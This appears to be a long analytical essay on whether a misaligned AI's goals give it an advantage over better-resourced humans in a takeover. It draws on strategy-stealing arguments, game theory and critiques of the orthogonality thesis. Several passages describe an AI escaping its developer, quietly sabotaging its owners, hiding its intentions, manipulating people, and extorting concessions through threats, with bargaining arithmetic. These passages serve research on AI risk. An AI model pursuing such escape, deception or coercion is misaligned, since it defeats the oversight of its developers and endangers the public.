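# Do a Misaligned AI's Goals Give It an Advantage Beyond Its Resources?

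## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems seize lasting control over human affairs, against the wishes of the people who built them. Much of the writing about takeover concerns why an AI might want such control, or how developers could prevent that desire. Arguing that a takeover could happen also requires explaining how the AI would win, because it would face companies and governments with far more money, hardware and people, and probably with AI systems of their own. Researchers disagree about whether the AI's goals would help it against such opponents, or whether only its intelligence and computing power would matter.

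In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) set out a simple version of the takeover story in order to criticise it. A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars on Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). Alice evades Alpha's oversight by uploading a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha now faces an *alignment tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of using an AI that does what its owners intend instead of one that does not. The escaped copy faces no such tax, so it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

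The problem with this story is that Alpha starts so far ahead. Xu and Shulman put its initial lead in resources at between a hundredfold and a millionfold. If output is proportional to resources and only the tax holds Alpha back, the tax would have to take 99% of Alpha's output to bring it down to Alice's level at the low end of that range, and 99.9999% at the high end. Faster growth would help Alice, but Alice would start very far behind. Xu and Shulman go on to argue that the copied AI is itself a valuable asset, which shrinks the gap. As the simple story stands, though, something other than the tax has to make up most of the gap. It could be Alice's lack of scruple, its intelligence, or the trillion dollars of computing and research that went into making it.

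### The basic terms

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An *aligned* AI reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that ASIS's *2026 international safety report* quotes, also calls goals misaligned if they conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), uses the word only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, which excludes ordinary malfunctions.

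A misaligned AI is *rogue* if it acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and *escaped* if it does so on hardware its developer does not control. Alice is both. An AI that quietly sabotages its developer from inside the developer's own data centre is rogue but has not escaped.

*Compute* means the computing hardware, and time on it, that people use to train and run AI systems. More compute in training yields a better system, and more compute in use allows more copies or longer thinking. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* attributes the rapid gains of recent years to compute, better algorithms, and larger and better collections of data.

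*Capability* is what an agent can do with a given amount of resources, not what it is willing to do. *Influence* is the agent's actual power over what happens, and it depends on capability, resources, position and opponents. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses North Korea to illustrate the role of opponents. North Korea's present weapons might have let it conquer the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are as well armed or better.

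People easily confuse capability with influence, especially when they use the word "intelligence." If intelligence just means success at achieving one's objectives, then "the more intelligent side wins" is true by definition and explains nothing. Carlsmith instead uses the word only for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, which leaves open whether those abilities bring control. They don't always do so. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

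The most extreme form of influence is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one agent impose its will on all others combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this level depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, so evidence that an AI could do terrible damage does not establish that it could take over.

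### Why bad goals do not add skill

The *orthogonality thesis* is the standard reason for treating an AI's goals and its power separately. Takeover stories pair bad goals with great power so often that readers can come to think one causes the other. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis holds that intelligence in this sense is independent of an agent's final goals, so almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. For example, a superintelligent system could devote itself to human welfare or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

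Bostrom notes that a system with very little intelligence may lack the memory for complicated motives, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. His orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is logically possible, so it leaves open how hard any given combination of intelligence and goals would be to build.

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that a very intelligent AI need not be kind. But if skill and goals vary independently, it also follows that changing an AI's goals from good to bad doesn't change its skill. For any misaligned AI, there could be an aligned AI of equal skill.

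In a thought experiment common in this literature, aliens offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would have to do the same planning as a machine built to value paperclips for their own sake. Likewise, an aligned AI told to find every route to a takeover, so that its owners could block them, could follow the reasoning as far as an AI that intended to take over.

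An aligned AI may need more compute or research than a misaligned one to reach the same level of skill. The extra that its owners must supply is called the alignment tax, and its size cannot be inferred from any thesis about which minds are possible.

Critics have argued that intelligence and motivation are less independent in practice than in theory. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses defenders of moving from the modest claim that strange combinations of the two could exist to the much bolder claim that the two have almost no relationship. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, suggests that some combinations may be far more natural and likely than others. Both criticisms bear on how likely misalignment is, but not on what a misaligned AI could do once it existed.

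Two recent critics go further and hold that goals do affect skill. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that agents which value intelligence and open options for their own sake will tend to outcompete agents attached to something like paperclips. An agent that values paperclips has to keep translating a human-scale idea into each new understanding of physics, which takes effort. By the same reasoning, an AI devoted to human welfare would need to make a similar effort, and an AI that cared only about its own growth would have an advantage over it. That advantage would come from the misaligned goals themselves. But the essay relies on an analogy with evolution and does not measure that effort, and its author concedes that a system with a narrow goal might win before selection had time to act.

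In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge, and that those values help them pick out the few steps worth considering from an astronomical number of possible ones. An AI that judged every step only by its contribution to one goal would face a search that no physical computer could finish. Heylighen concludes that forcing a single goal of this kind on a model would make it less creative and less intelligent.

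If Heylighen is right, being single-minded is a handicap for a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI need not be single-minded. People with ordinary, mixed human values have often seized power, and human text contains many examples of them.

An AI's goals can plainly give it a motive. Bostrom's companion thesis, *instrumental convergence*, holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, among them survival, resources and better technology. The idea is intuitive, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formalisation of it for power. Even a proof of the thesis would not show that these agents have the means to get what they want.

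### Three things "advantage" can mean

Someone who says a misaligned AI has an advantage may mean that it is more skilled, that it is willing to make a wider range of moves, or that it is in a favourable position.

Skill lets a chess grandmaster beat an amateur when both start with the same sixteen pieces. A more skilled AI similarly gets more out of each dollar and each computer chip. This kind of advantage does not depend on whether the AI is aligned.

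Willingness to do what others won't can give an advantage without any difference in skill. A courier who runs red lights crosses town faster than an equally skilled, law-abiding colleague on the same bicycle, though with a greater chance of a fine or a crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, notes that the copy of Alice still working inside Alpha faces legal and ethical restrictions that the escaped copy can ignore. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage would not restrain an AI. One of them is caution. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept.

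Position is the advantage that lets a bookkeeper who signs a firm's cheques steal more from it than an equally cunning burglar could. An AI may hold its owners' passwords because they trust it. It may run on servers where nobody thinks to look, or in so many copies that switching one off achieves little. Kokotajlo's comment also covers position, since the Alice inside Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans.

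### What misalignment causes and what merely comes with it

A stolen sports car outruns a police van because of its engine. The theft explains only why the police are chasing it. Similarly, misalignment may feature in every story about a powerful AI and add nothing to the AI's power.

Comparing two copies of one model, with the same hardware, access and opponents but misaligned goals in only one, would isolate what misalignment contributes. Any difference in influence that developed between them would be due to misalignment. Takeover arguments seldom hold everything else fixed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of the AI-risk debate into chains of steps. One pessimistic argument, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, starts from systems that are vastly more capable than people and also have goals at odds with human welfare. Another, with 6 chains from 4 speakers, relies on the gap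 in intelligence alone to conclude that humans cannot control AI. If the second argument works, the bad goals in the first explain why the AI would use its power against people but do not add to that power.

There are good reasons to expect bad goals and high capability to occur together. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three. More capable AIs are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone noticing, in part because some of the training that makes them capable, such as long stretches of trial and reward, also makes misalignment more likely. Their owners use them more and give them more access. And they are better at gaining power if they try. Only the third is an advantage in skill, and capable AIs in general have it, not just misaligned ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise describes misalignment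 as becoming more likely and more severe as capability grows, and attributes capability largely to compute.

The two-copies test gives different results for different senses of advantage. The copies are equally skilled by construction, but they differ in willingness, because an AI with no regard for law or human life can do things its twin would refuse to do. Misalignment isn't the only source of this willingness, though. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AI will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves have malicious goals, so a criminal gang with an obedient AI could do most of the same things.

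The answer is mixed for advantages that come from an AI's position. The aligned and misaligned copies have the same passwords and are equally trusted, but only the misaligned copy has a reason to hide its intentions and use that trust against its owners.

The distinction matters most for defence. If a misaligned AI's power comes from its capability, people with more aligned AIs of equal capability have good prospects against it, but if misalignment itself adds power, they could match its computing hardware and still lose. The correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous future systems will be. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence would confer, whether or not any system goes rogue.

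### Three views and where they part

On the first view, an agent's influence depends on its resources, whatever its goals, because a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy for any that a misaligned AI could use to gain influence. This premise is called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. On the second view, some goals allow strategies that agents with other goals cannot or will not copy, so a misaligned AI can gain more influence than its share of resources would give it. On the third, a large enough lead in intelligence outweighs any ordinary lead in resources, and goals determine only what the winner does with the world.

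The disagreement comes down to five points:

- **Rules and scruples.** The second view needs an agent to gain a great deal by ignoring them, even after the penalties and the loss of allies.
- **AI research with little compute.** An escaped AI that could improve itself through insight alone might overtake its better-equipped rivals; if progress depends on large experiments, it will fall further behind.
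- **The speed of acquiring money and compute.** A small agent's handicap matters less if it can close the gap in months.
- **Attack and defence.** The first view is safest where one unit of defensive effort cancels about one unit of attack, and weakest where defenders must outspend attackers many times over.
- **Position inside the developer.** A misaligned AI that never escapes already runs on its maker's hardware and helps with its maker's research, so the gap that troubles Alice's story may hardly exist.

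## First view: influence follows resources, whatever the goals

The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof about the board game Hex. In the 1940s, the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win, using an argument in which one player takes over the other's plan. People who hold the first view think humans could likewise copy any plan that would gain a misaligned AI influence, and would have far more resources to carry it out.

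### Stealing a strategy at Hex

Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Red wins with an unbroken chain of red stones from top to bottom, and Blue with a blue chain from left to right. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch Nash's proof, which runs as follows:

1. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so the game cannot end in a draw. Because Hex is also finite and hides nothing from either player, one of the two must have a strategy that wins against every reply.
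2. Suppose that this player is Blue, who moves second.
3. Red can then place a first stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow Blue's winning strategy as if Red had moved second. If the strategy ever calls for the cell that the spare stone already fills, Red places another stone anywhere.
4. A spare stone never hurts its owner, so Red wins. But both players cannot win, so the supposition was wrong and the winning strategy belongs to Red.

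*On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives two reasons why the argument works for Hex. The game is symmetrical, so every move open to one player has a counterpart for the other. It also has no *zugzwang*, a position in which a player would rather pass than move. Chess has such positions, so the argument doesn't work there.

Making a Hex board oblong breaks the symmetry between the players. The player with the shorter distance to cross wins even when moving second, as *Transfinite game values in infinite games* (2021) points out. The opponent couldn't use the winning strategy even if they knew it, because they have farther to cross. Much of the disagreement about the first view is over whether a contest with a misaligned AI would be more like the square board or the oblong one.

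The proof also shows that a winning strategy exists without showing what it is. Bodwin and Grossman proved that, for a broad class of symmetrical games that includes Hex, finding a winning first move is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Hex itself may be easier than the hardest games in the class, but researchers did not describe an explicit winning strategy for even a seven-by-seven board until 2002. A proof that humans have an adequate answer to a misaligned AI would likewise be of little use if they could not find that answer. In practice, they would have to watch what the AI does and copy it.

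### From one opponent to a hundred groups

In the competition over the future, many players move at once and divide a prize instead of simply winning or losing. Jessica Taylor proved a result about contests of this kind in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

In a *unit-sum game*, each of n players chooses an action and then receives a share of a single prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. They depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the environment, X, that the players may not know. The game is *symmetric* if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares in the same way, so that results depend on what the players do, not on who they are. A *coalition* is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

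Taylor's main theorem applies to a coalition that contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the other players' policies, it can secure at least (k−1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

Suppose that a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Each player stands for an equal unit of resources, and k is 100. The proof then takes three steps:

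1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. Each group independently follows the AI's own policy. If the AI chooses at random between two plans, each group makes its own random choice with the same odds.
3. There are now 100 groups of equal size doing the same thing in a game that treats them all alike, so each has the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1%, and the humans together expect 99%.

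The humans do not need to know X, because the AI's policy already reflects whatever the AI knows about it. If the AI has correctly guessed where to find a scarce mineral, the groups that copy its policy will look in the right places too. The 99 groups also do not need to keep a secret among themselves. Taylor worried that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but the proof only requires coordination within groups the size of the AI's.

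An expected share of 1% can still be dangerous. If the contest is a lottery in which one group ends up with everything, the AI has a 1% chance of taking over the world. The theorem limits the AI's average success, but people who worry about takeover may care more about its best case.

The guarantee also weakens as the AI's share grows. A reader's example in the discussion of Taylor's theorem involves five players who each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the rarer colour split the money. Two players working together can always come out ahead if one chooses red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, they lose three dollars between them. If they choose two blues and a red, they pay two dollars and get back only $1.50. When the payoffs are converted into shares of a fixed prize, the pair makes up 40% of the players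 but gets at least half the prize.

The three cannot copy the pair because three people do not divide evenly into pairs, and the one left over makes a loss. The problem nearly vanishes when the minority is small. Taylor's bound implies that humans can hold an AI with 1.5% of the resources to about 1.52% of the prize, while an AI with 40% could get 50%. Once the AI has more than half of the resources, the theorem no longer guarantees humans any share of the prize.

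A minority has no such protection even in a symmetrical game. Taylor describes one in which each player picks an action, and everyone who picked the most common action shares the prize. If there are 100 actions, a coalition with 51% of the players can choose one at random and have all its members play it. Each outsider has a one in a hundred chance of guessing that action, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the prize. Copying this method would gain the minority nothing, because it depends on having a majority.

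### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) used Taylor's argument to ask how much humans would lose if some powerful AIs were misaligned. The example above of 1% against 99% is his. In his version of the assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use, humans have an analogous one that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence over the long-run future.

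Influence is *flexible* if its holder can decide later what to do with it, as with money, land or computer chips. Christiano restricts the claim to flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want the far future to look like. An AI that wants paperclips can start making them today, while humans have no equivalent project to start on. But an AI that plans sensibly would first spend a long time gathering resources, and humans can do the same. An aligned AI could make the same investments as a misaligned one, with the profits going to humans.

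Some strategies gain influence by favouring allies, for instance by doing business mainly with people who share one's values. A group can copy such a strategy if its values are at least as common as its rival's. This is another reason why a minority often can't copy a majority's strategies, even though the majority can copy the minority's.

Christiano does not think the assumption is really true, and most of his post describes eleven ways it might fail, including threats to destroy things that humans value. He treats it as a good approximation because most ways of gaining long-term influence seem to depend on resources that are useful for almost any purpose. Some readers of the list have concluded that the assumption is simply false. Both sides agree on most of the exceptions but disagree about how large they are, and no theorem about symmetrical games can settle that disagreement.

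In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption". Dai thought Christiano was really proposing the goal of making strategy-stealing possible, for example by building aligned AIs that are as competitive as misaligned ones. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for an argument, but agreed that the research goal deserved its own name. Dai's reading makes the first view less reassuring, since the view's conclusion would hold only after people had achieved that goal.

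The starting shares matter as much as the copying. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity currently has all the power, meaning flexible influence over the future. AI systems can end up with all of it only if humans first give some up irreversibly, and humans who don't want to do that would do it only by mistake. If strategy-stealing works, an AI that escaped with 1% of the power would keep roughly 1%, so the mistakes people make while handing over control largely determine how much a misaligned AI ends up with.

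### An attempt to measure it

Christiano's definition leaves open what counts as an "analogous" strategy. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a more exact condition based on how evenly a method of building AI serves different goals.

Hubinger starts from *optimisation power*, which measures how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance. If only one in 1,024 possible actions serves a goal at least as well as the action an AI takes, the AI has 10 bits of optimisation power for that goal, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. To measure a whole system, Hubinger compares it with a *quantilizer*, an imaginary system that picks at random from the best fraction q of the available actions. A smaller q makes the quantilizer more selective and more effective. The system's optimisation power is −log₂ q, for the smallest q at which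 the quantilizer does at least as well as the system.

Suppose that developers use one training method to build many AIs, each with a different goal U from a set of goals Y. Hubinger calls the method compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of optimisation power across those goals is small. Because optimisation power depends on how rare a result is, it allows a fair comparison between difficult and easy goals.

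Hubinger's example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money but presumably also wants the world to be in a good state. If the AI had 10 bits of optimisation power for profit and 4 for the state of the world, its results would be in the top one in 1,024 for profit but only the top one in 16 for the state of the world. Pichai might give it a lot of influence because of the profits, or have to because competitors were using similar systems, and his other values would lose out. This could happen even with an aligned AI, at least if alignment just means trying to do what one's owner asks.

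The condition therefore describes a single system or training method and, unlike Christiano's assumption, doesn't cover how resources are divided between rivals. But it also applies to a world with only one powerful AI, which Christiano's assumption does not. If training works much better for some goals than others, two AIs with equal hardware can have unequal prospects because their goals differ.

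Measuring this for a real AI would be difficult. The measure needs a starting distribution over possible actions, and Hubinger's preferred one, a universal prior that gives more weight to simpler policies, cannot be computed exactly. He also acknowledges that the measure can go wrong for a goal that many actions satisfy equally well. A commenter pointed out that some goals take longer to describe than others, which can make a method look uneven when it is not, and Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. The definition makes the assumption clearer, but nobody can yet use it to check whether the assumption holds.

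### Relative power

Boaz Barak reaches a similar conclusion without game theory in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, so there is no absolute level of intelligence at which the existence of one misaligned AI means doom. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons, but ranks 178th in the world for output per person.

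Barak measures intelligence in units of compute, which he calls a simplification. Attackers use some of the world's compute to do harm, defenders use some to prevent it, and the rest goes to neutral, profit-driven work. Order survives today because societies spend far more on policing and defence than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Better AI makes each unit of effort more effective on both sides, so the same balance should hold as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates.

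On this view, neutral compute protects no one until somebody redirects it to defence. If attackers have 1% of the world's compute, defenders 9% and businesses 90%, the defenders' advantage is nine to one. It would be ninety-nine to one only if all the businesses' compute were redirected to defence. If AI also multiplies the effect of an attacker's effort by 30 but a defender's by only 10, the advantage falls to three to one. Barak recognises that AI may not help both sides equally and that the safe ratio could change. He also wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and other protective work at all times, so that the defenders' share doesn't depend on what is profitable.

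He gives several reasons to expect that the safe ratio will stay within reach:

- **Large attacks are disproportionately hard.** Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so the attacker's costs may rise faster than the damage.
- **Attackers are often not short of intelligence.** Barak thinks the defenders would have gained more from extra intelligence before Pearl Harbor, the attacks of September 11th and those of October 7th. Better calculation might even have persuaded the attackers to stay at home, since the results seldom served their aims.
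- **Defenders can get there first.** If aligned superintelligent AIs dominate, Barak expects them to discover dangerous technologies before misaligned ones do, which would give governments time to prepare. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can act quickly and impose harsh restrictions.

The historical examples are the weakest part of this case. All the attackers were humans who wanted particular political results and had limited skill, so the examples provide little evidence about an AI that could plan well and did not mind mass death. Critics also argue that releasing a pathogen may take far fewer resources than stopping one. The point about relative power still holds if Barak is wrong about the safe ratio, but a world that needed a thousand defenders for every attacker would be much harder to keep safe.

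Barak says at the outset that his views are uncertain and that he leaves out hedges for readability. He does not claim that humanity is guaranteed safety or that a misaligned superintelligence could not do massive harm. He also accepts that humanity would be doomed if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity. His optimism is about a world with many superintelligent AIs, most of them aligned.

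### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that a clever AI would soon become influential. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. They also argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts that have made it harder to reason about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They replace intelligence with two ideas, capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Power in this sense is close to what others in this debate call influence.

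Separating an AI's capability from its power gives people something to control besides its goals. A system that can design a factory has no power over the world's factories until someone gives it money, a contractor and permission to build, or it gets them some other way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and directing and supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

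Their companion essay of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates the thesis as a claim that a long causal chain links gains in AI capability to effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so a laboratory breakthrough does not transfer power by itself. The essay also names resilience as their approach to possible catastrophes. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into invention, innovation and diffusion, and stresses the large gap between a new model and a useful product.

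This supports the first view by suggesting that resources might matter so much because they are a large part of what turns capability into power. It does not show that a misaligned AI could never acquire them. The slow steps in the chain are mostly ones that law-abiding companies have to take, such as designing products and persuading customers to adopt them. A thief who breaks into a bank does not have to wait for the bank's customers to change their habits. An AI that its developer already relies on for research has also completed many of the steps, even if no product based on it has reached the public.

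Either Narayanan and Kapoor's argument or Barak's could fail while the other held. If people stopped supervising their AIs closely, capability would turn into power more easily, but Barak's balance could still hold if most of those AIs were aligned. Strict supervision would keep capability from turning into power so easily, but Barak's balance would still fail if defenders had little compute.

### What the argument needs to be true

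Taylor's proof and Christiano's use of it depend on a fixed prize, equal access to technology, and humans having aligned AI of their own. Each assumption supports a different step of the argument.

#### A prize of fixed size

Symmetry alone gives every group the same expected share, but the 99 human groups' shares add up to 99% of the original total only if that total stays fixed. Suppose the contest turns into a war that destroys half of everything worth having. The AI and each human group then expect 0.5% of the original total. Together, the humans are still 99 times as powerful as the AI, but they expect 49.5% of the original total instead of 99%.

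Copying a destructive strategy can also make things worse. If the AI threatens to poison the atmosphere unless it gets its way, 99 human groups gain little from being able to make the same threat, because they need the air and the AI may not. Barak's example of North Korea illustrates this difficulty as well as his own point. The country's weapons help deter much richer states from attacking it, so it has more influence over its own fate than the size of its economy would suggest.

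Barak's argument depends on how much defence it takes to cancel a unit of attack. It does not require a fixed total, because he is trying to limit damage rather than divide a prize.

#### Equal access to technology

A hundred groups that do the same thing can expect the same result only if the same actions work equally well for all of them. The AI's advantage might be a better algorithm that it keeps secret, or reasoning that nobody else can follow. Humans, like the Hex player on the long side of the board, might then see what it achieved without being able to repeat it. People who think that intelligence outweighs resources usually reject the first view because it assumes that the same actions work equally well for everyone.

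Humans must also know what the AI is doing, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to hide it. Taylor added that even a visible plan may not transfer directly, because the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances. If an AI gets rich by buying a particular port, 99 other groups cannot buy the same port. They have to copy the AI's general method for turning its situation into a plan, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour.

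#### Aligned AI on the human side

A human group with the same hardware as a misaligned AI can match it only if the group also has an AI that can use the hardware equally well. The alignment tax measures how far the group falls short. If influence is proportional to output and the tax reduces human output by 20%, humans' share of influence falls only from 99% to about 98.8%. A tax on growth is far more serious. If the misaligned AI started with a 1% share and doubled its resources every year while humans increased theirs by half, it would catch up in about sixteen years.

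Wei Dai thought the tax might be built into some plans for alignment. Under these plans, a safe AI defers to what its user wants in the short term and accepts correction. But users make mistakes, such as not understanding a complicated strategy well enough to see that it is worth copying. An AI that deferred to such mistakes would lose ground to a misaligned AI that had no user to consult.

Christiano replied that a user's short-term wish could be broader than starting a car company. The user could wish to acquire flexible influence and stay in control of it, and the AI could draw on everything that misaligned AIs know about which resources will be useful. Dai answered that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI was safe and on broad ones when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano said he meant what the user would want after reflection, but the exchange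 left open how an AI could reliably work that out. This matters because a user may not notice the mistakes of an AI that can pursue influence on a vague instruction.

The 99% figure also assumes that none of the AIs working for humans are misaligned. If 30 of the 99 human groups unknowingly relied on misaligned AIs, humans would control only 69% of the resources. These failures might well happen at the same time, because many organisations use the same few models, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. If misaligned AIs held more than half of all resources and cooperated, humans would be the minority coalition. The misaligned AIs could then copy whatever the humans did, and in some games they could take nearly everything.

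## Second view: some goals allow strategies that others cannot copy

People who hold the second view accept that bad goals do not make an AI more skilled, but they think some strategies open to one agent are closed to an equally skilled agent with different goals. For example, a tenant who is about to leave the country for good can credibly threaten to burn down a block of flats. The families who own the other flats may be much richer, but nobody would believe the same threat from them, because they would lose their homes.

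Christiano supplied many of the arguments for this view himself, as the eleven exceptions to his strategy-stealing assumption. They fall into seven groups according to where the advantage comes from:

| Source of the advantage | Exceptions | How serious Christiano thinks they are |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs or institutions for some goals only | AI alignment; institutions with their own agendas | Alignment is the most important exception; institutions are a real but smaller problem |
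| Humans are easy to kill or manipulate | Human fragility; persuasion as a weak point | People could protect themselves but might not accept the cost |
| Some values spread or last better than others | One-sided persuasion; drift between generations | Persuasion matters more than fragility; drift worries him much less |
| Some agents do not mind destruction | Threats in bargaining; recklessness | Threats could be a big problem; recklessness probably is not |
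| Some agents care only about the long run | Other preferences, such as spending and scruples | Probably small, though he is not confident |
| Simple goals are easier to combine | Unity and coordination | Probably not a big problem |
| Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations | Influence over the results of simulations | Very strange, but no obvious reason for copying to fail |

In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the exceptions and attributed only the two about destruction to the lack of a fixed prize. The others could help an AI even when the prize is fixed.

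### When people can build only some kinds of AI

Suppose developers can make very capable AIs but cannot make one that reliably does what its owners intend. Humans might then own 99% of the world's computers and still have no AI whose thinking they could trust. Christiano imagines a world where smart AIs inevitably want to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, but it would not help anyone with other goals.

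The advantage would be enormous and would grow, because AIs that do research and run businesses can earn money for more computers. But it would depend on which goals engineers knew how to train, not on whether those goals were bad. If every known training method happened to produce kind AIs, kind AIs would have the same advantage, and nobody could build an AI that pursued paperclips instead. Misaligned AIs would have the advantage only while engineers did not know how to train an aligned AI of equal skill. Once they learned how, the aligned AI could do the same research and run the same businesses.

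A majority could cancel the advantage by refusing to run AIs it did not trust, since it owns most of the hardware. But each company would still have a reason to run them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting each other would probably keep their 99%. Shah usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment, deploy the AIs anyway, and lose most of the resources to them.

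Institutions raise a milder version of the same problem. If people find it easier to build effective organisations around goals they can measure, such as quarterly sales, then measurable goals will gain influence. Christiano doubts that institutions are strong enough for this to matter much yet. A company of 10,000 people may be smarter than any individual, but most of its influence goes to employees and shareholders as wages and dividends.

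### Keeping people alive and in their right minds

An aligned AI has to keep its humans alive, both because they want to live and because its goal may be to do what a certain person wants, which people need time to work out. An AI devoted to paperclips doesn't need people to work out its goal. It could release an engineered plague, or wreck the ecosystems that supply people's food, without losing anything it values.

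Machines may be vulnerable too, since they depend on power stations, chip factories and much other infrastructure. Christiano leaves open whether this is a greater liability than humanity's need for air and crops. He thinks that in the extreme case people could be put into storage and revived later, but that this will almost certainly not be necessary.

Human fragility works like a fixed cost, because shelters and air filters for eight billion people cost about the same whether or not the world economy doubles. The AI's gain from it therefore does not grow over time. The deaths from a successful attack, however, are permanent. The majority can share the cost of protection and hunt for the attacker, but whether it can afford to depends on how much attack costs relative to defence.

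An attacker may be able to redirect an AI without killing anyone. If the AI serves whatever Paul wants, as in Christiano's example, changing what Paul wants is enough. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under strict controls, but most people would hate to live like that, and many would risk being manipulated instead.

Some values are also easier to persuade people to adopt. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to more subtle values. A computer might even search through millions of possible arguments for one that convinces people, whether or not it is a good argument. Gains from persuasion compound, because each convert brings resources and can help to convert others. The majority could agree to restrict machine-made persuasion, but it would have to do so before its own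 views changed, because afterwards it would see no reason to.

Values also change without anyone persuading people to change them. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to impose them on later generations, and Christiano regards this as the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. An AI whose goals stayed fixed would not have this problem. Christiano worries less about this change in values than about AI because he is inclined to trust future generations, who may be wiser. In 2019, he also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which humans would hand over to a new generation only if they chose to.

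### Threats and gambles

In Christiano's example of a threat, a minority with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. A standard model of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950, explains why half is a natural figure. If both sides care only about money, each gets what it would have if the talks failed, plus an equal share of whatever an agreement adds.

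If failed talks leave everything as it was, an agreement adds nothing, so humans keep 99 units and the AI keeps 1. If failed talks instead leave both sides with nothing, an agreement is worth all 100 units, and each side gets 50. Humans' larger starting share makes no difference, because they would lose all of it if talks failed.

The AI gets half only if humans believe the threat. Let p be the probability they assign to the AI carrying it out. Refusing is worth 99 × (1 − p) units to them on average, so they should give the AI no more than 1 + 99p in total. This limit is about 11 units when p is 10%, and it reaches 50 when p is just under one half. Even a threat that humans think is probably a bluff could multiply the AI's share several times.

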